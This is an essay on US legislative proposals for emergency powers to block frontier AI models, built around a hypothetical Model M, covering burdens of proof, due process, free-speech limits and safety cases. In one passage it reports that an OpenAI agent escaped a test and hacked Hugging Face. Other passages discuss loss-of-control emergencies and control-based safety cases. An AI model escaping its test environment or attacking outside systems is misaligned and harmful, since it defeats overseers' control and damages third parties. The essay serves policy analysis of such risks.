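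If "adequate evidence" has the same meaning in the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could keep a provisional order in place without showing that an imminent catastrophic risk probably exists. For a 45-day order, that is close to the reasonable-grounds standard. The Secretary who issued the order, or a hearing officer the Secretary had chosen, would also hear the developer's case. The hearing would probably do more to show the developer the government's evidence than to get the order lifted.

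The Act doesn't give a standard of proof for the written finding behind a final order. The Supreme Court's preponderance rule from *Steadman* applies to formal agency hearings, and this hearing probably wouldn't count as one. A drafter who wanted the Secretary to be more certain before a 90-day order would need to add "by a preponderance of the evidence".

The Act also bars courts from reviewing a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one, unless the developer argues that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days. If the Secretary had used a provisional order instead, the dispute could have ended before a judge looked at the evidence. The public might not have seen the reasons either, because the Secretary has to send every order to Congress within three days but would not have to publish a provisional order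 that expired.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal trial court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The Secretary would have considerable influence over how easy an order is to challenge. Before making the finding, the Secretary must apply the Department of Commerce's methods for judging these risks in a technical assessment, but only if the department has published any. This gives the department an incentive not to publish, which Congress could remove by requiring it to publish some methods within a year.

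The exclusivity clause has a similar weakness. It makes section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who relied on a lesser risk could argue that the clause didn't apply. For example, the government could repeat its June argument about foreign military intelligence. So the clause could leave officials freer to use export controls when the danger is smaller, which can't be what the sponsors intended.

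### Asking a judge first

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require a judge's permission to suspend a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the company confirmed circulating the draft on October 16, after Politico obtained it. The Commerce Department could ask the federal trial court in Washington to suspend a model over an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. No other department or official could suspend a model.

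This law would regulate Anthropic, and the June restrictions had taken two of its models offline. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson calling the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The company's interest is clearer in the choice of decision-maker than in the thresholds, because the House sponsors had already published the same two figures in July. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict a model and defend the decision later, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave the model on sale until the government had convinced a judge.

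US workplace-safety law lets some inspectors stop dangerous work themselves and leaves others dependent on a court. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out immediately. An inspector in an ordinary factory can only warn people and recommend that the Labor Department ask a federal court for an order. Courts can act quickly in such cases, and a judge with no stake in a dispute between a company and the White House is a good safeguard against retaliation. But a judge with no technical staff would have to assess a model's biological capabilities within days, relying mostly on the two sides' experts.

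The draft also provides for outside evaluators, whom AI companies could pay as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who identified an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. An evaluator who hopes for repeat business may still be slow to see a threat.

### Likely harm and substantial likelihood

If the government has to ask a judge for an order, the statute needs to state the test the judge should apply. Otherwise, the judge will probably use the ordinary test for a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts while a case is pending.

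The Supreme Court set out that test in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). A party asking for an injunction must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order is in the public interest. In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts had granted an injunction on the view that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough when the legal case was strong. The Supreme Court rejected that standard and lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged, mainly because the Navy needed realistic training.

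Government agencies don't automatically get an easier test. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the National Labor Relations Board asked a court to make Starbucks rehire workers while the board considered their case. The statute allowed any temporary relief the court thought "just and proper". The Supreme Court held that the *Winter* test still applied, because Congress had not clearly replaced it. If Anthropic's draft became law with similarly general wording, the government might have to show that a catastrophe was likely.

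For AI, that would be a very demanding test. Officials who put the chance of a deadly attack with Model M at one in a thousand would lose, however many people it might kill. Such a test can also let officials block a smaller risk but not a larger one. If "likely" means more than 50 percent, they could block a model with a 60 percent chance of causing 51 deaths (about 31 expected deaths) but not one with a 40 percent chance of causing 10,000 (4,000 expected deaths).

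Justice Ginsburg wrote in her *Winter* dissent that courts had traditionally used a sliding scale, sometimes granting an injunction on a lower likelihood of harm when the legal case was very strong. Congress could adopt a similar scale for AI, in which the required probability of harm falls as the number of possible deaths rises.

A statute could instead require a "substantial likelihood" of catastrophe, but courts don't use that phrase consistently, and it isn't always stricter than "likely". They mostly use it for a party's chances of winning a lawsuit. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held in 2005 that a substantial likelihood of success means only that success is likely or probable. The federal appeals court in New York treats a "clear or substantial likelihood" as a higher standard, which it applies to injunctions that go beyond preserving the existing situation. An AI developer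 could therefore face different tests in Atlanta and New York under the same statutory wording. Drafters who wanted a high threshold would do better to specify a numerical probability in the statute.

Tests of likelihood and imminence also exclude different dangers. If a model would almost certainly cause a catastrophe in five years, a substantial-likelihood test would let officials block it, but an imminent-harm test might not. The results could be reversed for a model with a two percent chance of causing a devastating cyberattack next week. A statute that required both likelihood and imminence would not let officials block either model.

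The FRONTIER Act avoids the *Winter* test. The Secretary issues the order without going to court, and the Attorney General can get an injunction to enforce it without showing irreparable harm. The judge only has to find that the developer has violated the order or is about to.

### Proposals with less settled wording

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent such risks and let the government block models it deems unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not decided how much power the government should have.

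"Deemed unsafe" may only be an aide's shorthand, but it would be a much lower threshold than an imminent catastrophe. The senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted in mid-September that no text was public. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by the end of the month. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

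Three House members published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". Her phrase resembles the "immediate and substantial danger" that lets the FDA terminate a drug trial without a prior hearing. The sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the bill's wording, so a court may never have to interpret her phrase.

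The AI Kill Switch Act, which Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, deals mainly with models that are already running. It would require developers to be able to shut their models down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that developers could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which models and incidents the law covers, so the threshold would depend largely on later rules.

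Descriptions of that threshold vary. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) refers to models the government "deems too dangerous", while the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) refers to systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". Either standard would be easier to meet than one requiring that catastrophe be likely, since many capable models could cause a catastrophe in some circumstances.

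| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Danger required, as published or reported |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent threat of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Senate talks | The government, with a role for the courts | Models "deemed unsafe" |
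| SAFE AI Act outline | The federal government | "A serious and immediate danger" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | An emergency, such as a loss of control |

### Can an unreleased model be an imminent danger?

A model that is still on its developer's servers poses no imminent threat to life. Even after release, someone who wanted to use it for a biological weapon would need time to find materials and do the laboratory work. If the law requires an imminent catastrophe, officials might never be able to block a model before release, when a block works best. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned Bureau of AI blog post, adds that proposals with this requirement assume someone can recognize an imminent catastrophe.

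Unreleased models can do damage directly. The OpenAI agent that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July ran partly on a model the company had not released. An order against release would not have prevented the hack, because the harm came from testing. The FRONTIER Act could cover such a case if the expected damage was large enough, since the Secretary can restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

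Whether a model that is dangerous only in other people's hands meets an imminence standard depends on whether the risk or the harm has to be imminent. Courts faced the same question under federal hazardous-waste law, which allows lawsuits over waste that may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court said the threat must exist now, although people may not feel its effects until later. Leaking chemicals can therefore be an imminent endangerment even if the cancers they cause will not appear for 20 years.

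A court has accepted that a weapon still years away can be an "immediate" harm. In 1979, the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Judge Robert Warren, of the federal trial court in Wisconsin, thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster. Although that would presumably have taken years, he found a threat of grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and blocked the article.

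The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, and the magazine then ran the article. No appeals court ruled on Judge Warren's reasoning, so it is weak authority, but it shows how a judge may read "immediate" when the information can't be taken back.

The FRONTIER Act's definition fits the wider reading, since "impending" describes the risk. A developer could object that this reading would make "imminent" redundant. The Act has separate rules for catastrophic risks, which large developers must report, and imminent ones, which can lead to an emergency order. If every catastrophic risk were imminent, Congress would have had no reason to separate them.

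But the word still has some use on the wider reading. A half-trained model that the developer plans to release in a year may present a catastrophic risk that is not yet impending but will be on the day before release. The definition is clear enough that the Secretary would probably win this point, even though courts sometimes consider the ordinary meaning of a defined term and "imminent catastrophic risk" sounds like a disaster that is about to happen.

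Courts could interpret other proposals differently. "Serious and immediate danger" could refer to either the risk or the harm. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft use both "threat" and "risk", and a judge could reasonably read an imminent threat of 50 deaths as requiring that the deaths themselves be imminent.

A third option for drafters is to adapt the federal workplace-safety statute, which defines an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before officials can remove it through ordinary enforcement procedures. An AI statute could similarly treat a catastrophe as imminent if waiting would leave the government unable to prevent it. Publishing a model's weights would often meet this test, but selling access might not if the developer could detect misuse and cut people off in time.

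Some safety groups would rather not rely on emergency powers. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent testing. Better testing would also make an emergency power more useful, because the Secretary can't identify a risk unless someone has looked for it.

### Two readings of Model M

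Suppose Model M is large enough for the FRONTIER Act to apply. If the Act requires only the risk to be imminent, officials can meet the timing requirement because the developer could release the model on day 31.

They would still have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material, and that the model's help goes beyond what is publicly available. If the model gave the testers a difficult step that they couldn't find in published work, the Secretary could probably make a preliminary determination, even though nobody outside the company has tested the safeguards. If the model only summarized a textbook, the Act's exclusion for public information would protect the developer.

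The Secretary could give notice on day 28 and issue a provisional order on day 30. If the developer asked for a hearing on day 31, the Secretary would have to decide by day 61. The provisional order would expire a week after the decision, and no later than day 68, unless a final order replaced it. A final order issued on day 68 could last until day 158, and the developer could not ask a court to review the evidence until that order was issued.

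On this reading, the emergency power could delay Model M for longer than the 21-day extension allowed on reasonable grounds. It might also be easier to use than the FDA's "unreasonable and significant risk" test, because officials could act on a preliminary view and wouldn't have to weigh the benefits. The developer's best protection would be its right to fix the problem. If the developer switched off the biology features and users couldn't restore them, the Secretary would have to lift the order or limit it to those features.

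If the harm itself must be imminent, officials would probably have to allow Model M's release, because an attacker would still need months of laboratory work. Stronger test results would not help much. Even if testers proved that any biology student could get past the safeguards, officials could not honestly say on day 30 that an attack was about to happen.

The result would change if the testers had found a hacking ability instead. Someone could use Model M to attack a hospital network on the day the model is released, so the harm could come soon enough to meet the standard on either reading. The stricter wording would let officials block the hacking model but not the biological one, even if the biological attack would kill far more people.

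## Who must prove what

Suppose officials take the extra three weeks to test Model M's safeguards, but the results are inconclusive. Two of the five testers got past the safeguards, but both were unusually skilled, and experts disagree about whether an ordinary attacker could do the same. On day 51, the official in charge thinks release is exactly as likely as not to create a significant risk. On this evidence, the developer may release Model M if the government bears the burden of persuasion, but the government may prohibit release if the developer bears it.

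In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a dispute between parents and a school district over a disabled child's education plan, the US Supreme Court remarked that very few cases end with the evidence evenly balanced. That is probably true of a trial in which both sides have called their witnesses. But an official with a few weeks of test results may be unable to say whether a disputed claim is 40 percent or 60 percent likely to be true, and will then have little to go on except which side bears the burden of persuasion. The burden therefore probably matters more often in AI cases than the rarity of exact ties suggests.

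### Who is asking for the order

Under section 556(d) of title 5 of the US Code, "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless a statute provides otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this rule to coal miners in *Greenwich Collieries*. When a hold is about to expire, the government is the proponent of an order to extend it, so the government has the burden of persuasion.

The same sentence has the opposite effect under a licensing scheme. Federal law treats a license as a kind of order, and the developer is the one asking for it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, for example, put the burden of proof on a company that applies to run a reactor. Congress could therefore move the burden to AI developers by choosing a license instead of a hold, without mentioning the burden.

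Who bears the burden of proof is less clear when a developer asks officials to lift an existing prohibition. The government could argue that the developer bears it because the developer is now the one seeking an order. A careful drafter would assign the burden for that stage too.

The default applies only to formal hearings, in which a statute requires the agency to decide on the record after hearing both sides. Agencies make most of their decisions less formally, and no general rule determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The FRONTIER Act partly fills this gap by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to show "adequate evidence" at a hearing on a provisional order. If the dispute reaches a court, the developer will usually have to persuade the judge that the agency acted unlawfully, even if the developer didn't have to prove anything to the agency.

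### The case for making developers prove safety

Model M's developer has had the model for months and knows what was in the training data, which safeguards its staff tried and abandoned, and what its own tests found. The government's testers have a few weeks and start with almost none of this information. ARI and the other groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September complained that AI companies have not been fully open about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models.

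Courts sometimes put the burden of proof on the party that knows the facts, but giving the other party access to information can also address unequal knowledge. The parents in *Schaffer* argued that the school district knew more than they did. The Supreme Court still left the burden on the parents, partly because the law already let them see their child's records and obtain an independent evaluation. A right to inspect Model M's test logs would similarly reduce the developer's advantage but wouldn't eliminate it, since testers may not have time to read thousands of files or know which ones matter.

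Incentives are a better reason to shift the burden of proof to the developer. If the government has to prove danger, a developer can benefit from skipping a test, because a bad result might block the release. If the developer has to prove safety, missing results count against it, so it has a reason to test early, while it can still retrain the model. Developers have other reasons to test, such as avoiding lawsuits and embarrassment, but those don't always outweigh the wish to launch first.

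Supporters also point out that the developer profits from a release while strangers bear much of the risk. That is a good reason to make the company pay for testing or compensate victims, but a weaker reason to rule against it when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the public also loses when officials block a useful model.

Mark and Scher describe how a full approval scheme might work, based on those for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. The developer would need permission to train a model, to publish its weights and to sell access to it, and would have to start making its safety argument before the model existed. The government could then catch some dangers earlier than it can with a pre-release hold, though a developer often can't predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

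### From a hold to approval: thalidomide

US drug law once had something much like a release hold. Under a 1938 statute, a company could generally start selling a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe.

Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data for thalidomide were poor. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. After reading that some British patients had developed nerve damage, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company withdrew its application in March 1962. By then, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad.

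Kelsey could not have proved in 1960 that thalidomide harmed babies. She kept it off the market by asking questions the company couldn't answer. Congress responded in 1962 by replacing the hold with approval regulation. Since then, a company has had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it, and the agency must refuse approval if the company's tests don't show that the drug is safe.

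The burden of proof also keeps good drugs from patients while companies gather evidence. British doctors had been treating high blood pressure with beta blockers for years before the FDA approved that use in 1976. People who might have lived longer with a drug are much harder to identify than people it has injured, so officials hear less about the harm from delay.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, consider whether drug approval would suit advanced AI. They describe approval regulation as making a license depend at least partly on the results of required experiments. The main attraction of the drug model is that companies spend huge sums on clinical trials because they can't sell a drug without them, which gives doctors much better information about what it does.

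Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy would work for AI, for four main reasons. The product is hard to define. Some harms are too uncertain for anyone to sensibly assign them a probability. The risks may spread from one system or user to others. And several organizations may share in building, adapting and running a model.

Model M illustrates the first and last problems. A pill normally contains the same chemical a year after approval, but a hospital might retrain Model M on its own records, connect it to laboratory equipment and give it to 5,000 staff. The developer could hardly have tested that version, and the hospital may not know enough about the original model to prove the new version safe. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation, but they suggest that governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve their tests.

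Delay would be another problem. A standard FDA review of a new drug takes about ten months, after years of trials, and a model could lose most of its value in that time.

### Safety cases

*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that their activities keep particular risks below limits set by a regulator. Their technical evidence would cover how the model behaves in tests, what researchers can learn from its internal workings, and how the developer trained it. For Model M, the evidence about training might include records showing that the developer removed virology papers from the data. The regulator would also look at the company itself, including its security, safety culture and emergency plans.

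A developer could present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The method is common in other dangerous industries. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the UK began requiring offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator.

*Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Clymer and three others, sets out four arguments an AI developer might make. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to stop it from causing one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more advanced systems, the developer could rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned people's trust.

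Model M's developer can't easily make the first argument, because the testers have already seen the model give useful help with a weapons task. It would have to rely on its controls. Here is a simplified safety case with invented numbers:

1. Over two years, 200 people try to use Model M for a biological attack.
2. The safeguards stop 95 percent of them, which leaves 10.
3. The developer's monitoring catches 80 percent of those in time, which leaves 2.
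4. Each of the remaining two has a one-in-500 chance of carrying out an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

The expected number of attacks is 0.004, which is a risk of roughly four in a thousand. If the regulator's limit is one in a thousand, the developer has failed to prove the model safe enough. It could reduce the risk to about one in a thousand by improving its monitoring to catch 95 percent of the people who get past the safeguards.

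The calculation also makes the weak assumptions easy to find. Nobody knows whether 20 people or 2,000 would try, and the final answer changes in proportion to that number. If the developer published the weights, users could remove the safeguards and avoid the monitoring, so steps 2 and 3 would no longer reduce the risk.

A safety case can look thorough and still be worthless. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed important dangers. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. AI companies under pressure to launch could easily make similar assumptions, so someone outside the company has to check the argument and have enough time to do it properly.

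### Proving a negative

Opponents are right that no one can literally prove a general-purpose model harmless, but a law doesn't have to require that. The FDA's food-additive rules state that complete certainty is impossible and define "safe" as a reasonable certainty among competent scientists that an additive is not harmful under its intended conditions of use.

The words "intended conditions of use" are harder to apply to AI than to a sweetener, which goes into food and drink. Model M might write software and explain blood tests, and its developer can't list everything people will try. A developer could still prove that it has dealt with a specified set of dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids, but the government would then have to accept that the developer has proved nothing about other dangers.

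The number of dangers also matters. Suppose the regulator lists ten independent dangers, and the decision-maker is 95 percent sure that Model M is safe with respect to each. The chance that it is safe in all ten respects is only about 60 percent. The developer loses if it must provide clear and convincing proof of overall safety, meaning a probability of about 70 percent, but the government also loses if it must instead show that at least one particular danger is more likely than not, because the probability of each is only 5 percent.

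Developers would find the first result unfair because no single danger looks likely, but a 40 percent chance of at least one serious danger is still worrying. A statute should therefore state whether officials must consider the dangers separately or together. That choice could affect more models than the choice of which side loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

Another objection is that large companies can best afford to prove safety. They can have a whole department writing safety cases, while a university laboratory may have three researchers and a grant. Smaller rivals might never enter the market, and the large companies may even lobby for harder tests. Fee waivers, which drug law allows, are one way to reduce this disadvantage. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new-drug application with clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first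 application.

A fee waiver doesn't cover the trials, which cost far more. Still, the objection is weaker for the models that most worry governments, because their developers already spend vast sums on training, and stronger for small groups that adapt existing models. Exempting minor adaptations would help these groups, but the exemption shouldn't cover changes that remove safeguards or add dangerous abilities.

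### Proposals that lean toward developers

Several proposals from 2026 would make developers produce more evidence. They go less far in making developers persuade anyone.

Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on September 24. It would require companies to test new models for safety and security before release (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). The bill would set up an AI Safety Board and give the government access to new models 45 days before release. The following Tuesday, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

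A duty to run tests is only a duty to produce evidence. If the tests are inconclusive on day 45, the board would need a rule for deciding which side loses and the power to act on it.

Warner had introduced a different bill in July, the Secure A.I. Development Act. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A developer that didn't would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, but it would not be fined for failing to prove the model safe. At the minimum rate, a year of noncompliance would cost $36.5 million, which a leading developer could easily afford.

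The July bill's definition of a frontier model comes closer to making developers prove a negative. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. To show that its model wasn't covered, a developer might have to rule out every modification a user could make. But this would only affect whether the developer had to submit the model for testing.

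Senators considered letting the Commerce Secretary request proof of reasonable steps and send government auditors to test products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). The talks stalled in September, and Reuters couldn't establish what would count as reasonable. President Trump suggested that existing powers were adequate, which made it doubtful that he would sign such a bill.

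Proving reasonable care doesn't prove safety. Model M's developer could show that it had hired good testers and fixed every flaw they found, but the model might still be dangerous. In an ordinary negligence case, the person suing has to prove carelessness. The Senate idea would at least make the developer explain itself first. But Rozen's account of the talks leaves open who would bear the burden of proof if a developer challenged a block in court.

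California's proposals are broader. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

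State standards would make a developer's task easier in one respect, because "Model M passed these eight tests" is much easier to prove than "Model M is safe". But the recommendations, as the governor announced them, leave open who would bear the burden of proof if an independent tester couldn't reach a conclusion. The developer would effectively bear it if the law forbade release until the tester had verified the model, while the state probably would if it could act only by declaring an emergency.

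The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treats evidence before release and a power to stop models as separate gaps in UK regulation. Filling only the first could leave officials with alarming results but no power to block the model.

### Developers produce, governments persuade

One compromise is to make the developer supply evidence about its safeguards but leave the burden of persuasion on the government. Other areas of law divide these two duties differently.

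| Decision | Who has to produce evidence | Who loses a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a new drug in the US | The company | The company |
| Canceling a pesticide's US registration at a hearing | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must first present a case for cancellation | The company |
| A typical US job-discrimination lawsuit without direct evidence | The employee shows basic facts, then the employer must give a lawful reason | The employee |
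| The compromise for an AI model | The government presents a worrying result, then the developer presents evidence about its safeguards | The government |

The compromise deals with much of the information problem. Because an assurance without evidence doesn't count, the developer has a good reason to test its safeguards, and officials don't have to discover from outside what the company already knows. Developers also don't have to disprove every danger an official can imagine.

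Requiring the developer to produce evidence works only if the law specifies what evidence. In a discrimination case, the employer has to offer evidence of a lawful reason but doesn't have to prove that this was its real reason. An AI developer could meet an equally light duty with a short memo and a few favorable charts. A statute should require the raw results, the exact version of the model tested, and any tests the company started and then abandoned, so that a company can't run ten tests and submit only the best three.

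A developer might instead submit far too much. If it sends 40,000 pages on day 27, a small agency could fail to prove its case because nobody had time to find the important page. Putting the burden of proof on the government is fair to the public only if the government has the resources to meet it. Deadlines, an indexed summary and more staff would help.

Ties would still go to the developer, which is harder to accept when the release is irreversible. The House of Commons committee lists stronger safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate need. A legislature could put the burden on the government when a company sells access through its own servers, and on the developer when it wants to publish the weights. In a tie, with belief at 50 percent, Model M's developer could then sell access but not publish the weights. This seems sensible because a mistake about access is easier to correct.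 But researchers and smaller companies would lose the most, because they often depend on published weights.

### A horse trainer's suspension

The US Constitution limits these choices less than one might expect. In *Lavine v. Milne* (1976), a welfare benefits case, the Supreme Court said that outside criminal law, who bears the burden of persuasion is not normally a constitutional issue. If releasing a model is ordinary commerce, Congress can probably require the developer to prove that the model is safe.

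The Constitution also requires due process, which generally means notice and a fair chance to respond before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. The government can sometimes act first and hold the hearing later. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), for example, it acted on a single test result.

Under New York's harness-racing rules in 1976, a trainer was presumed responsible for a drugged horse unless he showed otherwise. That year, a horse trained by John Barchi finished second in a race, and a laboratory found a drug in its urine. State officials suspended Barchi for 15 days. He said he didn't know how the drug had got there.

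The Supreme Court held that the test gave officials enough reason to suspend the trainer before a hearing, without first proving that he was at fault. But he was entitled to a prompt hearing and decision afterwards, and New York's law didn't guarantee either. Officials could take up to 30 days after a hearing to decide, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before learning that it was unjustified.

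By this reasoning, the day-28 report on Model M could justify a short extension before a full hearing, if the report was specific enough. But if the extension lasted 21 days, a decision on the developer's objections would have to come well before day 51. The comparison isn't exact, because the urine test provided evidence about a past event, while the AI test helps officials predict what strangers might do.

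The government can sometimes take longer. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court upheld a law under which a suspended bank official might wait up to 90 days for a decision after asking for a hearing. A grand jury had already indicted him, so an independent body had found probable cause. If an outside evaluator had confirmed the worrying result on Model M, the government could argue for more time too. That argument would be weaker if the evaluator worked for the agency that issued the order.

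Barchi already had a license. A developer asking for its first approval may have less protection, because due process covers a benefit only if the law gives the person a real claim to it. A developer under a release hold has a fairly good claim, since the law lets it release the model when the hold expires. Mark and Scher think due process poses little difficulty for an approval scheme, but they advise legislators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

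### If release is speech

Congress would have much less freedom if releasing a model counts as protected speech. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a state board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him, even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film.

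The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that the censor, not the exhibitor, must prove that a film is unprotected. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either allow the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the court's decision must last no longer than necessary, and the court must decide promptly. The Court thought an earlier Maryland case had moved far too slowly, because the film had waited four months for a first ruling and six for a successful appeal.

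Later cases give a better idea of what "promptly" might mean. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), customs officers had seized allegedly obscene pictures. The Court interpreted the law to require the government to start a court case within 14 days of the seizure, and the trial court to finish within 60 days after that.

A rule that required Model M's developer to persuade an agency, and set no deadline for a decision, would almost certainly fail this test. Yet Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold approval regulation, even if AI development or output is speech, as long as the scheme includes clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government has to justify a refusal. That last condition is in tension with making developers prove safety. The best way to reconcile the two is probably to require the developer to supply safety evidence when it applies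 and the government to justify any refusal in court, which is close to the compromise between the burdens of production and persuasion.

*Freedman* doesn't apply to every permit that affects speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without following the *Freedman* procedure, because officials didn't judge what people planned to say. Whether *Freedman* applies to an AI hold therefore depends on two disputed questions: whether a release is speech and, if it is, whether officials are judging its content.

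### Weights, outputs and content

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train models as speech, because programmers write, read and discuss them much as they do other text. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, because people don't explain ideas to each other with billions of numbers. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program meant for machines. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1999 decision about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court protected a program's human-readable source code but did not extend that reasoning to object code. The decision never became binding precedent.

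A developer could object to this comparison because Model M's weights produce essays, arguments and advice, while object code might run a washing machine. Mark and Scher accept that it may be hard to separate a language model's function from its expression. They also think courts would probably protect what a person writes with a model's help, much as they protect other human speech, but would be less likely to give the model its own right to speak.

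Users have a separate argument, based on the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court relied on the American readers' own rights rather than those of the foreign senders. Users of Model M could similarly claim a right to read its answers. But the law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that the First Amendment doesn't cover what AI systems produce.

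Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to hold that it was. The 2026 California ruling for Anthropic doesn't settle the question either, because it concerned the company's own public criticism, which is plainly speech whether or not Claude's answers are.

Even if release is speech, the government could argue that it is regulating what a model does, not the views it expresses. That argument is fairly strong for a model that breaks into hospital computers. It is weaker for Model M, because officials want to stop it from producing certain information about biology. Mark and Scher argue that blocking weapons instructions is more like banning conduct, but they concede that a court might treat it as a restriction based on content. The government would then have to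 satisfy strict scrutiny by showing a compelling reason and a narrowly designed rule.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) may support officials who want to hold back a model because they fear an attack many months away. The Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful skills such as using international law, and the government didn't have to show that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. But the law applied to people working with particular groups, and the Court stressed that it didn't restrict independent advocacy. Publishing a model for everyone is very different from working with a terrorist group, so the precedent may not apply.

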